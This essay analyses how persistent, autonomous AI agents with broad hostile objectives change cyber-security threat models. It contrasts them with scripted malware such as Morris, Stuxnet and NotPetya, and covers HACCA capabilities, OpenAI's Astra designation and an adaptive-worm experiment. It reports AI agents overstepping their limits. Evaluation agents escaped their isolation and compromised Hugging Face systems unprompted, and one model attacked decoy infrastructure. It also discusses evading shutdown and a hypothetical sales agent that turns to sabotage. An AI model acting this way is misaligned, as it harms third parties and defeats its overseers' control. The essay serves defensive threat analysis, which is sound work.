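# AI agents that pursue long-running campaign objectives, and what they change in the threat model

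## Threat models, intrusions and AI agents: the background

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can act on a computer, see the result and choose its next action. Companies use agents to write code and sort documents, and some attackers now use them to break into networks. A campaign is a series of operations that serve a common objective. An agent with a long-running campaign objective receives a broad hostile aim and works towards it for days, weeks or longer, choosing targets and methods along the way with little human supervision. Defenders have so far planned around attackers who sleep, cost money and have motives, and those plans may work poorly against such an agent.

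### What a threat model contains

A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what limits them. Defenders use it to decide which defences to pay for.

A regional hospital with a small IT department might list as its assets, the things worth protecting, its patient records, the system that schedules operations, and the laboratory and imaging machines that pass results across the network. The adversary it has in mind is a ransomware group, a criminal group that breaks in, encrypts the files and sells back the key. The group can buy stolen passwords, write convincing emails and exploit flaws in software that the hospital has been slow to update. But it has perhaps ten members, little patience for a victim that pays badly, and a fear of prison. The hospital chooses its defences to suit these assets and this adversary. It keeps backups off the network,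 asks staff for a second proof of identity at login, pays an outside analyst to look at alerts during the night, and buys insurance that comes with a negotiator. It does not prepare for a foreign intelligence service that taps its telephone lines, because it could not afford to.

Every threat model has to leave out some adversaries. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) notes that any system can withstand an adversary that does and observes nothing, but none can withstand an omnipotent one, so a defence is correct only relative to its threat model. In the paper's formal model, the adversary is a small machine that runs beside the program and can only read variables marked public and corrupt those marked untrusted. A hospital also chooses which adversaries to defend against, though it cannot define them as precisely.

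*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against deliberate attack, treats the threat model as part of the defence and divides it into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Stating these assumptions makes a security claim falsifiable. A hospital could hire ten outsiders to test the claim "ten outsiders without inside help cannot reach the backups", but "our hospital is secure" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure. A threat model can also start from something other than the adversary. In *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) start from selected data and model both attack and defence around them, so that an organisation need not rely only on generic lists of best practice.

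### Why the unstated assumptions matter

Each limit that a defender writes into a threat model is an assumption about the world. NIST's guidance on risk assessment asks organisations to identify these assumptions explicitly, including those about threat sources, threat events and vulnerabilities, partly so that somebody else could repeat the assessment and get the same answer. This helps because nobody checks an assumption that has not been stated, but it does not settle whether the assumptions are true. Cryptographic protocols, for instance, rely on assumptions about how much computing power an attacker has. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that even when such an assumption is stated, it can be hard to judge how far it holds for the running system, and how much of the protocol's guarantee is lost if it does not.

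Anderson, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, gives an old case that has aged well. In 1992 hundreds of customers sued British banks over cash-machine withdrawals that they said they had never made, and they hired Anderson as an expert. The engineers who built the machines had prepared for technically skilled attackers, code-breakers among them. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals and concluded that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. Some were plain theft: a bank with 50,000 staff that handed out cards and PINs through its branches could expect, he reckoned, about two such thefts by its own employees every business day. (He was working for one side and did not name all the banks, so outsiders cannot check every case.)

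When customers complained about withdrawals they had not made, the banks reasoned that a fault in their computers would scatter disputed withdrawals at random around the country. Most of them took place near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless customers. Because the banks had never considered their own staff as adversaries, they overlooked that a thief working at the local branch would also withdraw money nearby, and they took evidence against their threat model as support for it.

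A threat model that is right when it is written can become wrong later, even if the machines it protects don't change. Anderson notes that in many countries organised crime ignored cash machines for years and losses stayed low, but once it took an interest, the effect was dramatic.

The hospital relies on unwritten assumptions of this kind. One is that intruders need hours to get from one computer to the next, and the contract with the night analyst makes sense only if that is true. Another is that somebody will answer the negotiator's messages.

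### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists often describe an attack as a "kill chain", a sequence of steps from reconnaissance to final effect. They call a patient intruder an advanced persistent threat. *Transforming Cyber Defense* (Tallam, 2025) divides such an intruder's attack after reconnaissance into four steps: infiltrate, establish a foothold, explore and exfiltrate.

An intrusion at the hospital might go like this. The group reads the hospital's public website and staff directory, and finds out which login pages face the internet (reconnaissance). A clerk in the billing office opens a convincing email, which gives the group control of one unimportant computer. The group installs something that will survive a restart, or creates its own account, so that it can keep its access without tricking the clerk again. Then it looks for other machines it can reach, passwords it can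 find, and the people who administer the backups. It moves from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement, and tries to gain the rights of more powerful users along the way. The final step is the effect, which depends on the intruder's goal. A spy copies data out in small amounts, a ransomware group encrypts the files, and a saboteur breaks something.

During most of an intrusion, the intruder needs to communicate with its software inside the target's network. Command and control is the channel through which an operator (the person or group that starts an attack tool and sets its objective) directs that software and receives what it has found. The channel also helps defenders, who can detect and block traffic leaving the network.

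Breakout time is the time between an intruder's compromise of the first machine and the first successful move to another. During that time, a hospital can stop the intrusion by unplugging one computer in the billing office. Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone discovers it. A long dwell time lets the intruder learn which systems matter and where the backups are. A ransomware group ends its dwell time when it locks the files and demands money, while a spy has no reason to end it.

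Real intrusions are less orderly than the chain. Intruders fail, go back and try another way in, and they may work on several steps at once. Tallam objects that the linear picture also encourages defenders to react to each step after it has happened. The chain still provides convenient terms, and an attacker must still get through several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice if somebody is looking in time.

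### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, turns it into an agent by supplying tools, memory, instructions and sub-agents.

At each turn of the loop, the scaffold sends the model a text containing the objective, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a text that includes a request to use one of the tools, for example to run a search or execute a command. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back to the model. This continues until the model returns a message that the task is finished, someone stops the loop or the money runs out. Running a trained model to get its output is called inference. Every turn requires inference,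 so every decision by an agent uses computing power that someone has to supply.

Suppose the hospital's own IT department tells an agent to find all servers with outdated software. The agent requests a list of machines, gets three hundred names, and queries them one by one. Forty do not respond, so it looks for them in the purchasing records and works out their age from the invoices. The model produced that step without a rule about purchasing records, because its input contained both the objective and the failed queries.

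Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, describe the general design of an agent as a language model that does the reasoning, connected to persistent memory, tool interfaces, a human and an outside environment whose responses feed into the next decision. Long campaigns depend on the memory. Weeks of work produce far more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold stores notes and past results outside the model and retrieves the relevant ones when needed. Li and Zhu give the defensive example of an agent that connects a reused password today with reconnaissance it recorded weeks or months earlier. An attacking agent could use its memory to retry, in the third week, a login that failed in the first.

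The scaffold can also start sub-agents, which are further copies of the model, each with a narrower objective and its own loop. It passes their reports to the copy that holds the overall plan. One sub-agent can read documents while another maps the network. How many can run at once depends mostly on computing power and on how well the coordinating copy keeps track of them.

The human in the diagram can be involved to very different degrees. Li and Zhu favour what they call adjustable autonomy for defenders, in which an agent handles routine steps alone and refers risky or uncertain ones to a person. An attacker can use the same arrangement, or can state an aim, grant every permission in advance and leave the agent to run unattended.

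### RAND's scale of attackers

Judging how dangerous such a system is requires a general measure of attackers' capability. The most convenient is a scale of five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024 in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the definitions in full.

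| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing prepared | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Lone professionals; strong groups on low-priority targets |
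| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

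OC3 covers both insiders, such as a disgruntled network administrator, and teams of about ten people with up to $1 million for one operation. The insider lacks the team's money and staff but already has access to the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. When OC3 serves as a threshold for AI agents, it refers to the team's level of resources. Some researchers use the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, for a system that runs whole campaigns at that level or above without supervision.

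RAND stresses that the levels are thresholds along a continuum. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. The scale compresses money, skill, staff and prior access into one number, which loses a good deal of information. But because the definitions are comparative, they can cover software without being reworded. An operation belongs at OC3 if it is roughly as capable as one by ten such professionals, whoever or whatever carries it out.

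The levels also grade operations. A group of ten that could mount an OC3 operation will give a minor target much less than its full attention, which is why strong groups on low-priority jobs appear at OC2. The hospital may therefore believe it can hold off a famous gang when it has only stopped attacks that took a small share of one gang's time.

RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds with a given technique, but an attacker who makes many attempts is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 2 per cent, one attempt is a tolerable risk, but the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is about 64 per cent. The hospital's safety therefore depends partly on how many attempts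 attackers can make.

### Four assumptions

Much of the hospital's plan, and of security planning generally, leans on four premises about attackers that long-running agents put in doubt.

1. Attacks move at human pace. The night analyst has time to read an alert, think and telephone someone. Li and Zhu find the same premise in the standard detect-and-respond routines of security teams, which take for granted that threats change more slowly than people decide, and they argue that it no longer holds.
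2. Skilled labour is scarce. Experienced intruders are few and their months are expensive, so they spend them on richer victims than a regional hospital.
3. A person stands behind the attack. Somebody can be bargained with, frightened off, identified or arrested, and without that person's directions the operation stalls.
4. Somebody chose the objective. The attacker wants money, secrets or damage for a reason, and a defender who knows the reason can guess which systems are at risk and when the attacker will stop.

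## What persistence, autonomy and a strategic-level objective mean

An agent puts those four premises in doubt only if it keeps going for a long time, makes most of the choices itself, and has an aim broad enough to leave it important choices to make. Persistence, autonomy and the level of the objective are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others, though people tend to call all of them "autonomous". A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) may spread for fifteen years while making almost no decisions. An agent that breaks into a test network in an afternoon without human guidance is highly autonomous but not persistent.

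### What can persist: access, the agent, the goal

Security specialists usually use "persistence" to mean that an intruder's access to a network survives a restart, a new password or a software update. With an AI agent, the running agent and its goal can also persist. The running agent is the loop itself, with its scaffold, accounts and supply of inference. The goal persists if the same objective still governs the agent's choices after a setback, a restart or a month of work.

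Access to a machine can last longer than the purpose for which it was gained. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, a public catalogue of recorded attacks, includes a 2022 case in which intruders re-registered internet domains that an older piece of malware, ANDROMEDA, had used for command and control. They used those domains to send new malware to selected victims of the old infection in Ukraine. Whoever first infected the machines had evidently let the registrations lapse, but the infection still gave access to the domains' new owners, whose purposes may have been different.

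A goal can also outlive access. The same catalogue describes how the group APT41 broke into at least six US state government networks between May 2021 and February 2022, and in at least two cases broke in again after the victim had cleaned up. The defenders removed the access and the group still wanted it. (MITRE lists the campaign's goals as unknown, so analysts know this purpose mainly from the fact that the group came back.)

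People working in a group can easily remember their goal, but an agent depends on the text that its scaffold sends at each turn. If a summary written in the second week leaves out half the objective, the agent may spend another month working on the wrong thing. Stopping an agent does not destroy its goal, however, because anyone who has the objective and the notes can start a new copy on other machines. If a hospital cleans its computers, the agent loses its access, and if a cloud company closes the operator's account, the run ends, but the notes may survive in either case.

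### How often a person decides, and how much each decision settles

An agent's autonomy depends on how seldom a human makes decisions and how little each decision determines. Counting human interventions measures only the first, so it can be badly misleading. Suppose one operator approves each command that an agent proposes, two hundred times a day, and another writes to the agent once a week: "Leave the ministry alone and try its law firm." The second operator directs the campaign much more.

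Information theory gives a rough measure of how much an operator's decision settles. A choice among *N* equally plausible options settles log₂ *N* bits, so an operator who picks one target from a thousand candidates settles about 10 bits with a single message. Approving or rejecting a proposed action settles at most 1 bit, much less if the answer is nearly always yes, and nothing if it is always yes. If the operator rejects a share *p* of the proposals, each answer settles on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. With *p* at 2 per cent, that is about 0.14 bits, so fifty answers settle about 7 bits, less than the single choice of a target.

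Bits do not measure importance, since one refusal that spares an intensive care unit matters more than a choice among a thousand interchangeable servers. Counting them is still a useful corrective to percentages of work done. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that agents carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. That estimate does not show who chose the roughly thirty targets.

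### From a step to a strategic aim

U.S. Marine Corps doctrine defines a campaign as a series of related operations aimed at a strategic or operational objective within a given time and space. *Levels of War*, an older U.S. Army course text, assigns national objectives to the strategic level, the planning and conduct of campaigns to the operational level, and the techniques for winning battles to the tactical level. According to *Vice Versa* (2019), a paper published at West Point, doctrine treats a major operation as a series of tactical actions and a campaign as a series of major operations, so calling something a campaign depends on knowing what the smaller actions were for.

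For agents it helps to split the lower end more finely. Take a spy service that is interested in a trade negotiation:

| Level | Example of an objective | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Search the staff directory for one name | The wording of the search |
| Task | Find out which accounts can open the draft papers | Which records to consult, and in what order |
| Operation | Copy the drafts held by the ministry's law firm | The way in, the tools, how long to stay |
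| Campaign | Read the papers of everyone who prepares the ministry's position, all spring | Which organisations, in what order, which to abandon |
| Strategic aim | Know the country's position before the talks open | All of the above, and whether to break into computers at all |

A strategic-level objective, in this sense, describes an end state in the world and leaves targets, methods and timing to whoever pursues it. It does not have to be grand. For example, "Earn ten million from extortion by December" also qualifies, because it has the same form as the aim in the table's bottom row.

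The word "campaign" is looser in cyber security than in military doctrine. MITRE ATT&CK uses it for any grouping of intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. Its list ranges from a five-day ransomware intrusion to Operation Ghost, which began in 2013 and included attacks on several foreign ministries. Analysts make these groupings from outside, usually afterwards, and have to infer the common objective. MITRE counts Operation Dust Storm as one campaign, although by 2015 the intruders had moved from government and defence intelligence targets to Japanese companies supporting critical infrastructure, and had begun to attack Android phones. An entry in the catalogue therefore does not by itself show that anybody had a strategic aim, or that the activity went on for long.

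The STIX Project's *Defining Campaigns vs Threat Actors* separates a campaign, which is time-bounded activity against a set of targets, from the threat actor, which is the entity behind it. The document is part of the documentation for a format that organisations use to exchange reports of attacks. The distinction is useful here because it lets analysts record a campaign before they know who ran it, or whether people or software chose its targets.

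The military scheme has critics within the military profession. The operational level entered US doctrine in the Army's 1982 field manual as a link between tactical actions and military strategy. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, argues that the model was later used to relate tactics to national policy, which it does poorly, partly because strategy had spread beyond the military domain. Criminal gangs also have no national policy, so the levels are used here only to show how much an objective leaves open.

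Objectives at the higher levels also often lack the clear end point that lower-level ones have. According to The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a guide to US joint doctrine, the standing campaigns of American regional commands rarely have a single measure of success that would amount to victory. An agent told to "search the directory for this name" can stop when the search is done, but one told to "weaken this country's shipping industry" may never reach a point where the task is complete. If it takes the aim literally, it has a reason to continue for as long as somebody pays for the inference.

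### The HACCA definition

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, combines most of these ideas in one definition. A HACCA runs whole attacks on well-defended networks by itself for weeks or months, without continuous human supervision, and performs at or above OC3, the level of RAND's ten-person team. Ee, Rosen and colleagues expect such a system, possibly by the end of the decade, but have not found one yet.

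They require two sets of capabilities. The offensive set consists of automated multi-stage attacks, with techniques for avoiding detection and keeping access across several machines. The operational set keeps the agent itself running: setting up infrastructure, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies, and evading shutdown. There is no separate set for persistence of the goal, although the paper notes that an agent outside its operators' control would have to stay focused on its objectives while others tried to tamper with it. This seems to be a gap, because an agent that loses track of its aim after a few weeks is no longer pursuing a campaign, even if it has excellent tools and plenty of money.

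Ee and colleagues measure autonomy by the length of the tasks a system can handle, in the working time of a human expert. This measures what a system can do alone, but the operator decides how much it does alone in a given campaign. An operator can supervise a very capable agent closely or let a mediocre one run unsupervised. Ee and colleagues recognise that an operator might set up the infrastructure by hand or restart the agent after a shutdown, though each intervention gives investigators another chance to trace the attack to a person. They expect that risk to push operators towards leaving more to the agent.

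They chose OC3 as the threshold because they think attacks at this level change from opportunistic efforts into strategic campaigns, and states begin to take an interest. That is reasonable for a report on national security, but the threshold combines skill with breadth of aim, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent with the skill of one competent professional, working for half a year through a list of poorly defended clinics, would not meet the definition but would still disrupt a regional hospital's plans.

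### OpenAI's "Critical" level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the nearest thing to an official test of whether a model can act on a broad aim. It sets out which capabilities of the company's models call for which safeguards, with two levels for cyber security, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools and without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute novel attacks from end to end against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

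Only the strategy condition concerns the level of the objective. Since either condition is enough, a model can be Critical without ever having acted on a high-level goal. The framework covers long unsupervised action separately, under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction. This is a research category, which means that OpenAI was still developing the threat model and had set no threshold. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", which includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources, is also a research category.

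OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), its first designation at that level. The announcement does not specify which condition Astra met. OpenAI's stated reason is that Astra, if suitably equipped, can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks "without a person guiding each step". This is close to a paraphrase of the exploit condition, and most of the published evidence also concerns finding and exploiting flaws.

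The most telling experiments are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely deployed browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not contribute ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate run, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

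The model had almost complete autonomy within each run, but people had picked the target and the goal. The objective was therefore at most an operation, and it lasted for a day or two. These runs are good evidence for the exploit condition but weak evidence for the strategy condition. A set of long offensive scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, is more relevant to strategy. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, with an average success rate of 59 per cent. Irregular also reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its tests of real software and hardware, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own results. The two teams may define "hardened" differently.

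So Astra's designation does not establish that it can run a campaign from a one-sentence instruction. It may be able to, but OpenAI has not published a test of that. The framework's wording may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

### If the operator vanished

One test for all three properties is whether the system would keep choosing new operations that serve the same end if its operator vanished. To pass, the agent has to keep running, choose whole operations as well as steps, and keep an objective that extends beyond the current operation. An agent with only a month of prepaid computing power can still pass for that month, which is long enough to matter to its victims.

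An old computer worm that is still spreading does not have a strategic-level objective. Its author may have died or gone to prison while its copies carry on, so it has persisted far better than any current agent is likely to. But each new infection repeats the same operation. The worm selects machines by rules its author fixed before release, and it cannot switch from spreading to something else that would serve the author's purpose better.

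The result is less obvious for a two-hour penetration test, an attack that a company orders on its own network to find weak points. Suppose the client gives the agent one broad prompt, "find a way into our network and write a report". The agent selects the machines, changes its approach when something fails, and finishes without supervision. If the client never came back, the agent would complete the report and stop. It fails the test for a strategic-level objective because its objective was a single operation. OpenAI's browser experiment fails in the same way, because people supplied the next objective after the model had beaten the weaker build. These results don't show that the model would have been unable to continue under a broader aim.

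An agent with a strategic aim may run in a scaffold that pauses after each operation until the operator types "go on". This agent passes the test because it does not need the operator's judgement. It would fail on a literal reading, since it would wait forever without the operator, but a few lines of code could type the words instead. The pause still matters because the operator can type "stop", and police can interrupt the campaign by arresting the operator, at least until a colleague takes over or automates the reply.

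In the last case, a company gives a business agent a year to make its product the market leader. In the spring, the agent advertises and adjusts prices. In the summer, with the target slipping, it begins to sabotage a rival's online shop. If the company's managers disappeared, the agent would keep choosing operations that serve sales, including sabotage for as long as it seemed to help. It therefore passes the vanished-operator test, even though nobody had a hostile aim. The test identifies systems that can continue a campaign by themselves. Whether anyone meant the harm is a separate question that depends on where the objective came from.

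### Delegated, derived and unset objectives

A hostile objective is delegated when the operator explicitly gives it to the agent. It is derived as a means when the operator gives the agent a different objective and the agent adopts the hostile one because it helps achieve the first, as in the sales case. Sometimes the objective doesn't come from any operator's instruction, even indirectly, for instance when a fault in training produces it.

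There is no sharp line between delegation and derivation, because even in a delegated campaign the agent works out each operation as a means to the goal. The useful question is whether the harm was part of the instruction. A practical check is whether the operator would recognise what the agent did as what they had asked for. That is hard to answer when a manager writes "beat them, and spare me the details", and the manager may have intended it to be.

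Derived objectives already occur. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber security evaluations in which the company's agents, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. They appear to have settled on the break-in while working to complete an exercise.

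How readily this happens depends on the model as well as the instruction. After the incident, OpenAI set up decoys around the hardest tasks from the evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra never tried to reach them. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

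### Whether agents only execute human strategy

A sceptic can reply that little of this is new. When a minister wants a port closed, a general plans the campaign and a lieutenant decides which road to take, but everybody agrees that the strategy is the minister's. By the same reasoning, an agent given an aim is another subordinate, and the attacker is still the person who gave it that aim.

The sceptic is right that the operator is to blame. The operator had the motive, started the agent and could have chosen not to, and is the one a threat of prison might deter. But the minister in the example settled much of the plan by naming the port, whereas an operator who asks for ten million by December names no target. The agent then decides who gets hurt. It also decides how to interpret the aim (including whether stolen money counts if the victim may recover it), how to weigh a quick profit against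 the risk of exposure, how much damage is acceptable, when a victim is worth a second attempt and when the work is done. A human subordinate makes many of these choices too, but is limited by fatigue, conscience, fear of arrest and a general sense of what the boss would never want, so the boss does not have to write those limits down. An agent may have some of these limits through its training, but an attacker will look for a model with fewer of them or try to persuade the model to ignore them.

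Those delegated choices make up most of a defender's threat model. If the hospital's analysts obtained the operator's exact instruction, they would know the motive but still couldn't tell whether the hospital was a target, because the operator wouldn't know either.

How far the sceptic is right about strategy therefore depends on how broad the instruction is, which can be estimated by counting the quite different campaigns that would fulfil it. "Copy the negotiating drafts from this law firm before Friday" allows a few variations on one operation, and an agent that carries it out is a tool in the ordinary sense, however clever its methods. Thousands of campaigns, with almost no victims in common, would fulfil "Ten million by December".

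## How such agents differ from scripted malware

Scripted malware is hostile software whose authors fixed all its possible responses before they released it. An AI agent can be given an aim such as "Ten million by December", but a computer worm's author would first have to turn that aim into rules for which machines to try, what to send them, and what to do when the first method fails. Some scripted malware has run for years without supervision and done more damage than any known attack by an AI agent, so lack of supervision doesn't distinguish agents from scripted malware.

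Scripted malware carries out responses written in advance, while an AI agent's model generates them during the attack. A script's programmers anticipate situations, write a test for each and attach an action to the result. Four yes-or-no tests distinguish at most 2⁴ = 16 situations, and an analyst with a copy of the program can list what it will do in all of them. In a situation its programmers did not anticipate, the script still carries out one of the actions they wrote, or stops. No such list exists for the decisions an agent's model makes, because the model works out a plan from the record so far, and that plan may be one that no person ever considered. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls the scripted kind of attack "encoded logic" and the agent kind "generated logic".

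Like scripted malware, a language model is a fixed program, in the sense that its weights normally don't change while it runs. But nobody wrote its response to each situation, and an operator can redirect it by changing a sentence of its objective, without changing any code.

### One blocked route

Suppose hostile software is running on a clerk's computer in a hospital billing office, and its next target is the server that schedules surgeries. The two machines used to exchange files directly, but the IT department closed that route last month.

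When a fixed script tries the route and gets no reply, it follows the one rule its author wrote for that case. If that rule is to wait an hour and try again, the script will retry every hour for as long as the computer stays on.

A worm with a list of fallbacks tries the passwords stored on the clerk's computer, then a known flaw in the server's software, then a list of common passwords. If the hospital has fixed the flaw and none of the passwords work, the worm has reached the end of its list and goes on to another address. It doesn't try to get in through the laboratory computer that sends results to the scheduling server all day, because it has no rule about laboratory computers.

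An agent adds the refusal to its record of everything else it has observed. If the record mentions the laboratory computer, the model may propose going there first. It may also propose waiting until an administrator logs in to the clerk's machine, or dropping the server because the objective was a list of next week's patients and the billing office already has one. Neither the script nor the worm could make this last decision, because their programmers knew why the server mattered but gave them only the instruction to reach it.

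The model may also produce a useless plan, such as retrying the same connection. A new plan is not necessarily a good one, and a well-chosen list of scripted fallbacks will often outperform a mediocre model.

### Three worms that ran without supervision

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that within a day infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. If one way of breaking in failed, the worm could try others, including exploiting flaws in two common programs and guessing passwords. Morris apparently wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so each arriving copy checked whether another was already running. He expected administrators to fake a positive answer, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. A machine that the worm reached 71 times would therefore end up with about 1 + 70/7 = 11 copies.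 The accumulated copies slowed machines so much that everybody noticed.

The Morris worm ran without human intervention after its release only because Morris had made all the decisions beforehand. It had no strategic objective and could not adjust its one-in-seven reinfection rate when that rate defeated his purpose. If Morris intended a quiet demonstration, the worm exceeded that scope within hours.

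Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is a harder case because it did serve a strategic aim. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant to delay the country's nuclear programme. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the software had to work without outside instructions. It carried a precise description of the target machinery and interfered only where it found that configuration. By September 2010 it had spread far beyond its intended scope, to roughly 100,000 computers, about two-fifths of them outside Iran, but on nearly all of them it did no physical damage.

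Stuxnet fails the vanished-operator test because the software did not contain its aim, which stayed with the people who commissioned it. If Iran had replaced the centrifuges with a different type, Stuxnet would have kept looking for the old ones until its developers sent an update. It could not have switched to targeting the plant's suppliers or engineers, though either might have served the same end.

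NotPetya shows how poorly fixed rules can serve an attacker's aim. In June 2017 attackers, whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, sent it to Ukrainian companies inside an update to a local accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the files. It exploited flaws in Windows and used passwords it collected from infected computers, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to well-maintained ones on the same network. It reached other countries, including Russia, through the internal networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

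If the aim was to hurt Ukraine, NotPetya could not tell whether a given network was relevant to that aim. Its developers could have written a crude rule to keep it from spreading outside the country, but either did not think of it or did not care. An agent with the same aim could have checked whether each new network was relevant, though it might not have stopped at those that weren't.

### Malware that changes its code or consults a model

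Many programs fall between scripted malware and agents, and the use of AI does not by itself determine where they fall. Attackers now often use language models to write malware, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports productivity gains from this in the last quarter of 2025. A program written this way is still scripted malware if it has only fixed responses.

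Polymorphic malware, which long predates AI agents, encrypts or rewrites its own code with every copy, so no two copies look alike, but they all do the same thing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a version of PROMPTFLUX that prompts Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. Google found PROMPTFLUX still in development and unable to compromise a network. The model does not decide whom or how to attack, so PROMPTFLUX is better understood as polymorphic malware with a new method of disguise than as an agent.

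The same report documents PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine. Google calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL contains a plain-English request for commands that collect documents and system information, rather than the commands themselves. It sends the request to a model, runs the commands the model returns and passes the results to the attackers' server. The model only supplies the commands for a step the attackers have already chosen. The results never go back to the model, so PROMPTSTEAL can't recover from a failed command any better than a script could.

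CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows malware program found by the security company Cisco Talos, uses AI models to choose its next action from a fixed menu, to which they cannot add. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), it has four commercial models vote on whether to steal data, inject code, or make itself persist on the machine. If the vote is tied, the DeepSeek model's choice wins. The copy that Talos examined contained placeholder access keys, and the researchers never saw it run against a live target.

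Other attackers have gone further and let the model adapt to what it finds. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in* (2026), several groups have used open-source penetration-testing frameworks that change tactics in response to what the target returns. Google also found a server with a framework that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch repaired, drafts an attack and runs it without human involvement. Its author chose the order of the stages, but the framework produces a new attack each time, so it is already an agent, though one with a narrow job.

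### An adaptive worm in a test network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, ran the most detailed experiment on whether generated plans can drive a worm. They built a network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of servers, workstations and small connected devices running many versions of Linux and Windows. They planted at least one weakness common in real networks on each machine, either a published software flaw or a mistake such as a default password. The worm used an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) published in 2025 and small enough to run on a single graphics processor. It started from one machine with no information about the network, and its objective was to compromise as many machines as possible.

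The researchers ran 15 trials of seven days each and did not intervene. In an average trial, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. Because the worm was able to alter its own code, the researchers did not trust its logs and checked the machines independently. (The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, a figure that the press repeated. It matches their share of the 31.3 weaknesses, and they are 70 per cent of the 33 machines.)

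Only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the weakness and picked a suitable technique but then wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from another copy that started its reasoning afresh. Five independent attempts would have had a 1 − 0.56⁵ chance of at least one success, or about 94 per cent, but roughly ten machines in the average trial were never compromised. Some were presumably hard for every copy of the model, and others may have needed more than a week.

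In one test the worm attacked three additional machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. It received the public descriptions of these flaws while it was running, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A traditional worm would have needed a new release to exploit these flaws.
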